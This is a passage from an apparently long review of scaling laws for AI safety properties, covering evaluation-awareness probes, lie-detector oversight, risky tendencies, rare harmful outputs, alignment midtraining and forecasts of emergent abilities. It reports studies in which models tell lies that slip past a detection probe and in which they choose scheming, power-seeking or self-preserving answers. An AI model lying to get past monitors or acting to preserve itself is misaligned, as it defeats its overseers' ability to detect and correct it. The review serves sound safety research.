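| Llama 3.2 | 1, 3 | 0.87, 0.69 |

A model with a billion parameters has the highest score, and in Gemma 2 the score falls steadily with size. Some of the differences within Qwen are small enough to be noise, but Gemma's drop of 0.17 is too large for that. Manek also checked whether the models had memorized the test prompts and found no sign of it, which weakens one argument for excluding Qwen.

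The only models the two studies share are from the Qwen family, which the first study set aside, so the second doesn't directly refute the first. The second study was also done by one independent researcher, who used the same set of prompts and tested no model above 32 billion parameters. Still, we can't use a law that holds in some model families and reverses in others to forecast the next model unless we can tell which group it belongs to.

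A high probe score also doesn't mean the model acts on the difference. When Manek asked the models directly whether a prompt came from a test, the 1-billion-parameter Llama did no better than guessing, despite having the highest probe score. So Chaudhary and colleagues' claim that their law can forecast deceptive behavior goes well beyond what they measured.

Model size can be a poor predictor of behavior. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared 12 models on how faithfully their written reasoning reflects what led to their answers. The number of parameters active for each token explained 7% of the variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%, while one with only 5.1 billion active parameters scored 84.9%. Differences in training probably matter more than size, but comparing models from many developers can't separate the two effects.

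### Lie detectors that work better in larger models

Comparing models from one family, all given the same additional training, removes much of this confusion. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues at the safety organization FAR.AI did this with five Llama models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). They wanted to know whether a lie detector could keep a model honest when the people judging its answers are easy to fool.

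The method works as follows:

1. The researchers train a probe on the model's activations to tell truthful answers from deceptive ones.
2. The probe checks pairs of answers, one truthful and one deceptive, and flags those that look deceptive.
3. A careful, expensive reviewer scores the flagged answers, and a cheap, gullible one scores the rest.
4. The resulting preferences train a reward model, which then trains the language model.

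In simulations of both reviewers, a lie beats the truthful answer 73% of the time if the probe misses it and 12% of the time if the probe catches it. With a probe that catches 60% of lies, a lie therefore wins about 36% of comparisons overall. Although this average seems to favor honesty, a good reward model can learn which lies the probe misses and reward those in particular.

At the strictest setting, where the probe caught 99% of lies in the training data, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from the 1-billion-parameter model and 14% from the 405-billion-parameter model. Larger models did better, but 14% is still a high rate of undetected lying. The test questions gave models a reason to lie by including sensitive facts that an honest answer would reveal.

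Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether the rate of undetected lies falls with model size but didn't fit a formula. A power law drawn through the two end points implies that each tenfold increase in size cuts the rate by about 29%. Lowering it from 14% to 1% would then take more than 50 million times as many parameters. Two points are too few for a forecast, but the calculation shows that a clearly favorable trend can still be too slow to solve the problem.

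The trend was reliable only when the probe caught at least 80% of lies. In that range, it remained significant even without the largest model, which the researchers ran with only one seed. With weaker probes, the Llama result depended on that single run, and Qwen 3 showed no significant trend when the probe caught 70% of lies or less.

The overall decline also combines two opposing tendencies. At the weaker settings, larger reward models learned the gullible reviewer's preference for undetected lies better, which pushes toward deception. But the larger language models lied less even before reinforcement learning, and this outweighed the effect of the reward models. If the two tendencies change at different rates, the total could start rising at a size nobody has tested. Fitting a separate curve to each tendency would give an earlier warning of this than fitting one to the total.

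The data used to train a probe can matter more than the size of the language model. When set to catch 90% of lies, a probe trained on the same kind of data as the language model wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers. Probes trained on two other datasets flagged 3.7% and 14%, and for Qwen the rate was as high as 67%. At 67%, the expensive reviewer has to check most of the honest answers, so the method saves little work.

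### Risky answers before any safety training

The developers of the Llama and Qwen models had already trained them to follow instructions. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, instead trained 255 models from scratch on ordinary text to see which risky tendencies grow with computing power. They trained 85 models on each of three text collections, using 10^18 to 10^20 operations per model.

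Their formula compares two kinds of error, each of which follows its own power law in computing power F. Dividing one by the other gives

G(F) = γ·F^Δβ,

where γ sets the initial ratio and Δβ is the difference between the two exponents. If one error falls with an exponent of 0.10 and the other with an exponent of 0.05, Δβ is 0.05, and the ratio between them grows by 12% with every tenfold increase in computing power. Both errors improve, yet the gap widens.

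The researchers grouped 154 sets of AI-written questions about AI risk into five clusters and measured the probability that each model assigned to the risky answer. In the clusters on self-improvement, self-replication and gaining influence, that probability rose with computing power. For scheming, it changed by between −0.06 and +0.02 percentage points per tenfold increase in computing power, depending on the text collection. For incorrigibility, meaning resistance to correction, it fell by 0.03 to 0.39 points.

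Held and colleagues conclude that scale alone makes some risks worse but doesn't produce adversarial ones. That is a fair description of models this size, but even the largest used only about 1/6,000 as much computing power as Chinchilla. If scheming requires abilities that such small models lack, one would also expect a nearly flat line before a jump. The line also measures agreement with statements about scheming, which is very different from scheming itself.

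The researchers checked on outside models that loss could predict MMLU accuracy, but they did not do the same for the risk clusters, so nobody knows whether the slopes continue.

### Trends that reverse

Some tendencies get worse as models grow and then get better. In 2023, Ian McKenzie and colleagues published a collection of tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, gathered through a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize. The same year, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that performance on such tasks can recover in still larger models, which gives a U-shaped curve.

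Accuracy on questions about popular myths might fall and then rise as models grow. Suppose each question has four options. A small model that has learned neither the myths nor the truth guesses at random and is right 25% of the time. A medium-sized model has learned the myths and is right 10% of the time. A large model has also learned that the myths are false and is right 60% of the time. Anyone who extrapolated from the two smaller models would expect the large one to be almost always wrong. Measuring the smaller models more precisely would not correct this prediction, because neither has the ability that reverses the trend.

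Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, claims to have found a general rule behind such reversals. The rule concerns the truthfulness test TruthfulQA and a second benchmark, HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. For two neighboring sizes in a model family, Amin defines the coupling as

γ = (change in TruthfulQA score) / (change in HellaSwag score).

The coupling between reasoning and truthfulness is the change in TruthfulQA score for each point gained on HellaSwag. If HellaSwag rises from 40 to 50 while TruthfulQA falls from 36 to 34, the coupling is −0.2. According to Amin, the coupling is negative below a critical model size and positive above it, so as reasoning improves, truthfulness falls in small models and rises in large ones. For the Pythia family, the estimated critical size is 3.5 billion parameters.

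That number has a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, so the turning point could be beyond the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion. Estimates for other model families range from 0.12 to 7 billion. Phi and Qwen3 show no negative coupling at any size, which Amin attributes to better training data.

The main evidence also fits poorly with a reversal within Pythia. Amin presents the correlation of −0.989 between the two benchmarks as applying below the critical size, but it covers all eight Pythia models, including the two largest, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. If truthfulness had started to rise with HellaSwag above 3.5 billion parameters, those two models should have moved the correlation further from −1.

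The coupling is also a ratio of small differences, which makes it very noisy. On a test with 800 questions, a score of 31% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If TruthfulQA falls by one point while HellaSwag rises by four, the coupling is −0.25, but random error in the TruthfulQA score could easily make it positive.

Amin argues that narrow models cause the conflict, because dividing both scores by the model's width turns the negative correlation into a positive one. But dividing any two scores by the same growing number tends to make them positively correlated. Suppose one score rises from 30 to 60 and the other falls from 40 to 30 as the model becomes ten times as wide. The adjusted scores then both fall, from 30 to 6 and from 40 to 3. Amin acknowledges this problem and offers a separate test of the output layer as support.

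In one part of the work, Amin fitted an equation for five benchmarks to Pythia and used it to predict the scores of Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The average error was 5.6%, compared with 10.2% for the best simple curve. This test is harder than those applied to most safety scaling laws, although according to a caption the TruthfulQA part was also fitted to Llama 1, which would make it easier. Predicting five benchmark scores fairly well also doesn't establish that a change of regime occurs.

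Amin covers 63 models from 16 families. The finding that truthfulness can fall as small models improve agrees with earlier work on inverse scaling. However, all three benchmark pairs for which Amin reports a conflict include TruthfulQA, so the pattern may reflect how people chose its questions. A stronger test would use more than one measure of truthfulness, and several seeds at closely spaced sizes around the supposed threshold.

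### Rare behaviors and the number of queries

A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. Anthropic has fitted a scaling law for this gap, in which the model stays fixed and the number of queries varies.

For each test query, the researchers estimate p, the probability that the model gives a harmful response. Most queries have a tiny p, so what matters is the most dangerous one. As *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) explains, the highest p among n queries should follow

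−log p_max = c·n^(−b),

where c and b are constants fitted to the ten highest values in the test set. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm, so −log p_max is 13.8, and b is 0.2.

| Number of queries | −log p_max | Chance of harm from the worst query |
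|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 3.5 | 3% |
| 1 billion | 0.87 | 42% |

A model can therefore show nothing alarming in a test and still cause serious trouble after release. The forecast also depends heavily on b, since a value of 0.15 would lower the estimate for a million queries from 3% to 0.7%. This sensitivity is a bigger problem when the fit uses only the ten highest values, because the result can change depending on which queries were in the test.

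Under this law, −log p_max approaches zero as n grows, so p_max approaches 1, the maximum for a probability, without exceeding it. A similar transformation would help in fitting scaling laws to probe scores for evaluation awareness.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* extrapolated from as few as 900 queries to as many as 90,000. For requests for dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. It also forecast how likely a model was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action on its worst query, with an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for simpler methods.

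These tests rely on future queries resembling the test queries. People looking for weaknesses will send different ones. The fit also has to be redone for each new model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also forecasts the worst case on unseen queries, but both its evaluation queries and its simulated deployment queries come from one collection of 309 questions, each paraphrased 25 times. Success there is weak evidence that the forecasts would hold if people started using the model differently.

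Across these attempts, the clearest successful forecasts are on axes other than model size.

| Property | Axis | Form of the result | Range | Forecast checked beyond the fitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from a flawed reward model | Distance from the starting model | Formula with two coefficients | KL divergence up to about 6 nats | Yes, up to about 10 nats |
| Evaluation awareness | Model size | Power law without a published exponent | 0.27 to 70 billion parameters | No |
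| Undetected lies | Model size | Downward trend | 1 to 405 billion parameters | No |
| Risky answers | Computing power | Slopes for five clusters | 10^18 to 10^20 operations | No |
| Truthfulness and reasoning | Model size | Equation for five benchmarks | 70 million to 12 billion parameters | Partly, on three Llama 2 models |
| Worst response to any query | Number of queries | Power law | From as few as 900 queries | Yes, up to 90,000 |

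### The amount of alignment training

The second axis of Olah's map was the amount of training signal about human preferences. The reward-model experiments come closest to measuring what happens along this axis. Gao and colleagues varied both the number of labeled comparisons and the size of the reward model, and found that extra data doesn't help at first.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that, all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. In one test, the loss was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons only reduced the loss to 0.684, so the models needed new examples, not just more training. Someone who had tested only the smallest datasets might have concluded that human feedback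 was useless.

The threshold came at nearly the same amount of data for large and small reward models, although this contradicted some of OpenAI's unpublished results. On Olah's map, the boundary would run straight across, because the outcome depends mainly on the amount of signal and little on model size. However, the threshold only separates reward models that have learned something from those that haven't, and an aligned language model requires much more than that.

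The reinforcement-learning formula also predicts how much fresh feedback should help. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal stages and train a new reward model on new comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same at every stage and the distances add up, the final score is

R = d·(α − β·log d + β·log k).

The extra term, β·d·log k, grows by the same amount each time the number of stages, k, doubles. With β = 0.5 and d = 2.7, that amount is about 0.9. Gao and colleagues derived this but did not test it, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

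Alignment signals can come from documents as well as preferences. Tice and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well or badly. OpenAI reports that models trained on the good-behavior documents chose the aligned action about 75% of the time, compared with about 60% for those trained on the bad-behavior documents. A scaling law for this effect would relate the number of such documents, and perhaps model size, to the model's behavior. According to OpenAI, the work left open how the effect scales to the most advanced models.

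OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compared three copies of a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misbehaving AI, and the third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training but no safety training, which might have hidden the effects of the documents.

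On multiple-choice questions like those behind the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. The gap was smaller on questions from a textbook. In realistic conversations, the first two models scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the third. On tasks where the model acts with some independence, such as coding problems that it can pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

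The documents on bad behavior sometimes helped as much as those on good behavior. OpenAI suggests that both may have made alignment more prominent to the model, so that it later learned good behavior more easily. In that case, the documents' topic would matter more than the behavior they describe, so the number of documents would be the wrong variable for a scaling law, or at least an incomplete one.

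The experiment can't show the shape of any such law, because it used one model size and one amount of text, about 340 million tokens. OpenAI acknowledges that this may have been too little text. That possibility is worth taking seriously because the reward models learned nothing until they had 2,000 comparisons, but only runs with several amounts of text could settle it. Those runs would also need to include the realistic tests, since a curve fitted only to the multiple-choice questions would have shown a benefit that mostly disappeared in the realistic tests.

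## Forecasting a transition before it happens

To forecast when an ability will appear, a developer has to predict where a curve crosses a line, which is much harder than predicting the curve's height at a given point. Suppose the loss on some task follows

L(x) = L∞ + C·x^−α,

where x is the model's size or the computing power used to train it, and L∞ is the loss that remains at any size. If a model can do the task once its loss falls to ε, the ability appears at

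x = (C / (ε − L∞))^(1/α).

Exponents in scaling laws tend to be small, so 1/α is large and magnifies every error. With α = 0.10, the ratio in brackets is raised to the tenth power. The first row of the table uses α = 0.10, C = 10, ε = 1 and no floor, and each later row changes one value.

| Change | Ability appears at |
|---|---|
| None | 10^10 |
| α is 0.11 | 1.2 × 10^9 |
| C is 11 | 2.6 × 10^10 |
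| The floor is 0.1 | 2.9 × 10^10 |
| ε is 1.1 | 3.9 × 10^9 |

Raising α by 0.01 reduces the x at which the loss crosses ε by a factor of eight. At x = 10^10, though, the two curves give losses of 1 and 0.79, so the predicted loss changes by only about a fifth. A 1% error in α moves the crossing by about ln(x) percent, which is 23% here. If the loss floor is above ε, no model ever crosses the threshold. Small models whose loss is still far above both values provide little evidence about whether the floor is above ε.

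Forecasters can't reliably avoid this arithmetic by assuming that abilities will arrive in the next model in the same order as in existing ones. Wang points out in *Coupled Scaling* (2026) that a different exponent, coefficient or floor can change the order, and that the order alone doesn't reveal which of them did. Suppose a new training recipe makes an ability appear at 10^9 instead of 10^10. Either α rose from 0.10 to 0.111 or C fell from 10 to 7.9. At a stricter threshold of ε = 0.5, the recipe brings the ability forward by a factor of 20 if α rose, but by a factor of only 10 if C fell.

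Wang also reanalyzed published training histories of four models from three families, covering 29 tasks, some of which were components of others. The order in which models learned a combined task and its components was not clearly more consistent across models than the order for that task and unrelated simple tasks. Agreement between models, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.029 higher for a task's own components by one measure of when a task was learned and 0.068 lower by another, and both uncertainty ranges included zero. An initial analysis without this comparison had suggested unusually strong agreement.

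### Sampling until a small model succeeds

One way to forecast a jump is to measure small models precisely enough to detect improvement before the jump. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, had a model answer the same question repeatedly until it succeeded once or twice or had made about 100,000 attempts. If the first success comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000, whereas an ordinary test would record zero.

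They then fitted the success rate P to

P = exp(−c·N^−α),

which has the same form as the earlier formula for exact matching. With this formula, log(−log P) falls along a straight line as log N rises. They fitted a separate line to each question, because an average over easy and hard questions bends even when every question follows the formula. For questions that the smallest models never solved, they used the loss on the correct answer to fill the gap.

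To test the method, they trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the scores of a 2.4-billion-parameter model.

| Task and training text | Measured success rate | Forecast | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs, code only | 5.990% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
| Writing programs, code and general text | 4.279% | 4.402% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about dates, code and general text | 0.346% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
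| Naming films from emoji, code and general text | 0.261% | 0.311% | 19% |

The paper's headline figure, a deviation of 0.05%, is the best of these four. The target model was also only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used for fitting, so the forecasts covered a short distance. That model solved just 6% of the programming problems, which left the steep part of the curve untested. The method doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, where guessing produces far more successes than a small model's real ability does.

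Hu and colleagues also found tasks that didn't fit the formula. In five of eight tests built around deliberately odd patterns, success curved upward from the straight line. The other three had too few successes in the smallest models to classify. Needing several correct steps can't explain the upward curve, because the hardest step increasingly limits success, which bends the curve downward. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model may contain two circuits for the same task, and that the initially weaker one improves faster with size.

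A made-up example shows how such a circuit could make a forecast wrong. Suppose that at relative size x, the first circuit succeeds with probability exp(−10·x^−0.1) and the second with probability exp(−100·x^−0.5), and the model uses whichever is more likely to succeed.

| Relative size | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 100 | 0.18% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 0.67% | 4.2% |
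| 10,000 | 1.9% | 37% |

A forecaster with data up to size 100 would see a nearly perfect fit to the first circuit and predict a success rate of 1.9% at size 10,000, when the true rate would be 37%. More sampling wouldn't help, because at size 100 the model still relies on the first circuit. Hu and colleagues showed that a formula with two circuits fits their accelerating curves better, but they didn't use it to predict a larger model.

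### Finetuning small models to bring the jump forward

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, worked with models that were still at chance. Finetuning, which means further training on examples of a task, makes the ability appear in weaker models, and more examples make it appear in weaker models still. If this shift is regular, a forecaster can work backwards to the point where the ability would appear with no finetuning at all:

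1. Finetune many checkpoints of a small model on different amounts of task data.
2. Describe accuracy as flat until pretraining loss falls to some value E, and rising in a straight line after that.
3. Fit E(D) = k·(log D)^a + c, where D is the number of finetuning examples and k, a and c are constants.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt would contain.

They fitted this to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the loss at which the ability appeared. Few others have attempted to forecast an ability in larger models while the smaller model still performs at chance.

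Snell and colleagues removed the later checkpoints from the fit to measure how early the forecast would have worked. On MMLU, it worked with models trained on 4.3 times less compute than the first model with the ability. The factor was 3.9 for grade-school math problems, 2.3 for a test of grammatical judgment, and 1.9 for common-sense questions.

The standard for success was loose, since a difference of a tenth of a nat corresponds to a nearly fivefold difference in computing power under the corrected Chinchilla formula. A successful forecast could therefore be off by about as much as the method's whole lead, although many were closer. On the mathematics problems, one forecast failed even though another made with less data had succeeded.

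Snell and colleagues also tried their method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. All three Llama 2 models they tested, including the one with 70 billion parameters, solved fewer than 0.2% of the problems. They predicted that the ability would have appeared at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, if Meta had trained larger Llama 2 models on the same data. Nobody can check this prediction without a Llama 2 model of that size.

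Forecasting a transition by finetuning small models requires a training set for the ability, which may not exist for something like long-term planning. It's also unclear why finetuning moves the threshold at which the ability appears. It might speed up a change inside the network or bring out something the network could nearly do already. In the second case, the small model would be closer to having the ability than its ordinary test scores suggest, which matters if other people can finetune it.

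### Evidence from other models and earlier checkpoints

Training a family of small models for every forecast is expensive. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) instead uses about 100 public models and reduces each one's benchmark scores to a few shared measures of capability. Model families differ in how efficiently they turn computing power into gains on these measures, but models with the same values should perform similarly on a new task, even if they come from different families.

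In this framework, several supposedly emergent abilities rose along a smooth S-shaped curve and were predictable from weaker models. In the most demanding example, simpler benchmarks precisely predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps. Because a model has benchmark scores only after it has been trained, this result shows that scores on one kind of test can predict scores on another. To forecast a model's performance before training it, a developer would also have to assume that its family's efficiency stays the same.

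The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a related approach by Zhang and colleagues (2024), who look for simpler tasks whose results in small models correlate with a harder ability that appears later. Like the shared axes, these tasks help only if the correlation holds beyond the models used to find it.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network trained to continue the accuracy curves of language models. It receives the accuracies measured so far, the amount of computing power used between measurements, and the probabilities the language model gives to about 256,000 individual tokens. The token probabilities matter because two models with the same average loss can differ in which tokens they predict well. The network learned from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters,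 each tested on 66 tasks.

After seeing the first 20% of a new run, the network predicted accuracy over the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. Logistic curves, which use an S-shaped formula to relate accuracy to average loss, had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave them the true later losses. The network's 80% prediction ranges contained 77.6% of the results. The tests included Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and a hybrid model that isn't a pure transformer.

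A low average error doesn't show that the network can anticipate jumps. On MMLU its error was 2.0 points, compared with 2.1 for a version given no information about loss and 3.9 for always guessing the average score from earlier runs. The scores varied so little that there were few jumps to predict. The network also needs the first 20% of a run before it can predict the rest. In a Pythia run that is 60 billion tokens, long after induction heads have formed, so it can't forecast the best-understood transition in language models. A developer can therefore use it to decide whether to stop a run, but not whether to start one.

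### How often downstream scaling laws fail

Scaling laws often predict performance less reliably than they did in these successful tests. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data on laws that predict task performance from pretraining loss. Such a law should be a straight line after the usual transformations, but they found a close fit in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could also alter the trend completely.

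A good fit to known results is also weaker evidence of predictability than a correct forecast. If only 39% of cases fit a straight line when all the data are available, someone with only the smaller models might have predicted even fewer correctly.

Pretraining loss seems to be a better guide to a model's abilities when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models with the same pretraining loss and the same training data have similar abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training text, and the second gained abilities at a higher loss on a shared set of test documents. Their method correctly predicted which version would gain the MMLU ability first, but only because they fitted each version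 separately. A developer who improves the training text for the next model can't assume that the old loss thresholds still apply.

### Warning signs inside the network

Nanda and colleagues described three ways in which looking inside networks could help predict such changes:

- If researchers can explain large models in detail, they can track the parts of each mechanism as it forms, as they did with the rotation method in grokking.
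- If they can fully explain only small models, those explanations can help them design measures for recognizable fragments of large ones.
- If large models remain too hard to explain, an automated tool or a general measure that works for any task might still track progress that people don't understand.

They considered the second scenario relatively plausible, and the recent forecasts follow it. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers and used the previous-token head, which induction heads depend on, to predict when each model would learn to copy repeated patterns. When the head's score passed a set level, Howe forecast that the model would learn to do this 975 updates later, give or take 150. After calibration on half the runs, the forecast range contained the true time in all 15 of the others.

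Training loss could rank the runs equally well by when they would gain the ability. But the best loss cutoff, chosen in hindsight, gave only 50 updates of warning, so it detected the change as it happened rather than predicting it.

Howe then fixed the rule before training new models. It worked for all ten models in a wider design trained on less repetitive text, and for nine of ten trained on a different artificial language. It would have failed under other changes, since halving either the learning rate or the batch size made the delay between the alarm and the ability about 2.3 times as long. A proportional rule worked better. It predicts that the ability will appear at about 1.19 times the number of updates at which the alarm sounds. If the alarm sounds at update 5,000, the forecast is update 5,950, with a range of 5,550 to 6,800. In a final test at a new learning rate, the ability appeared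 within the proportional rule's range in all five runs.

An alarm also has to stay silent when no transition is coming. Howe trained models that couldn't learn to copy, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer, and the alarm never sounded. But in a language where the previous token was useful for other reasons, it sounded in all ten models that couldn't learn to copy. Requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same time removed these false alarms. Ordinary text gives a model many reasons to attend to the previous token, so the simple alarm might well be unreliable there.

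Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, applied a similar idea to public models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Dong used five Pythia models to set the constants that relate the two heads' timing. Then, while induction in six other models was still at its starting level, Dong predicted when it would appear. The median error was 5%, and all six forecasts were within 25%. Other reasonable cutoffs gave median errors of 4.4% to 13%. Dong also made forecasts from 200 randomly chosen heads instead of the real precursor, and these were no better than guesses.

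In another experiment, an internal measure rose above its control before a model could do the task. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) studied a model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. The measure was meant to detect whether the model processed the content of a question rather than just its form. It reached 93.25, above both the control's 88.5 and the preset threshold of 89.5, when the model answered only 2.5% of new two-step questions correctly. This is evidence that something useful was present early, but it doesn't show when the ability would appear.

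None of these studies used a smaller model's internals to predict an ability that only a larger model would gain. Howe and Dong each predicted a later checkpoint from an earlier one in the same training run. Dong's constants carried over to models outside the fit, including one from a different family, but the forecaster still had to observe the precursor in the model being forecast. Both are independent researchers working with small models, and both mainly studied one circuit, whose precursor others had already identified.

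Dong's results also show that a precursor seen at one model size can mislead at another. In the larger Pythia models, the ability to learn labels from examples in the prompt appeared about five times later in training than induction did. The 70-million-parameter model never gained this ability in 143,000 updates, although, according to Howe, it does form induction heads and later partly loses them. A forecast based on the larger models would therefore have wrongly predicted that the small model would learn labels once it had formed induction heads.

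The closest thing to a forecast across model size is a different measurement by Dong, of how much of the training material must contain repeated passages for induction to form. In a 70-million-parameter model, none of 12 runs formed the circuit when the share was 26% or less, but four of five did at 28%. Larger batches didn't make up for a low share. The minimum fell to about 17% at 410 million parameters. Dong's fitted formula is

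minimum share ≈ 0.26 · (N / 70 million)^−0.26,

which gives about 8% for a model with 7 billion parameters. This is the kind of prediction Olah had in mind, and it would be easy to test. But it comes from only three model sizes, and Dong presents it as a hypothesis.

### What developers and institutes do

The best-known forecast by a developer is still the one OpenAI reported in 2023 for GPT-4. Snell and colleagues credit it with predicting performance on some tasks from models that had used 1,000 times less computing power, compared with a factor of four for their own forecasts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI extrapolated abilities that smaller models already had to some degree, whereas Snell and colleagues tried to predict when an ability would first rise above chance. OpenAI didn't disclose its method and acknowledged that some abilities remained unpredictable.

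Frontier safety frameworks, in which developers set out how they will handle dangerous abilities, mostly rely on testing existing models. Dong describes this as running evaluations at intervals and reacting to the results. If a developer tests each time computing power quadruples, an ability could appear just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. A forecast that extended to four times current computing power, as it did for MMLU, would just about cover that gap, but one that extended only to twice the current level, as for the common-sense questions, would not.

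Using warning signs inside the network would require more preparation. Howe points out that a developer of the largest models has only one run to observe and no comparison runs in which the ability is blocked. Without comparison runs, developers can't measure how often an alarm would be false. Howe suggests creating them by removing the training data that teaches the ability, and rechecking the alarm whenever the training recipe changes. For most worrying abilities, researchers would first have to find a precursor.

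Government institutes also follow trends across models from different developers. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems for the British government, published a trend for autonomous cyber capability. New models exceeded it within months. The institute plotted capability against calendar time, so the trend combines the effects of larger models, better data, new training methods and higher spending. It is useful for judging how soon defenders need to be ready, but it would give the same forecast for two very different models released on the same day, so a developer can't use it to predict the effect of doubling a model's size.
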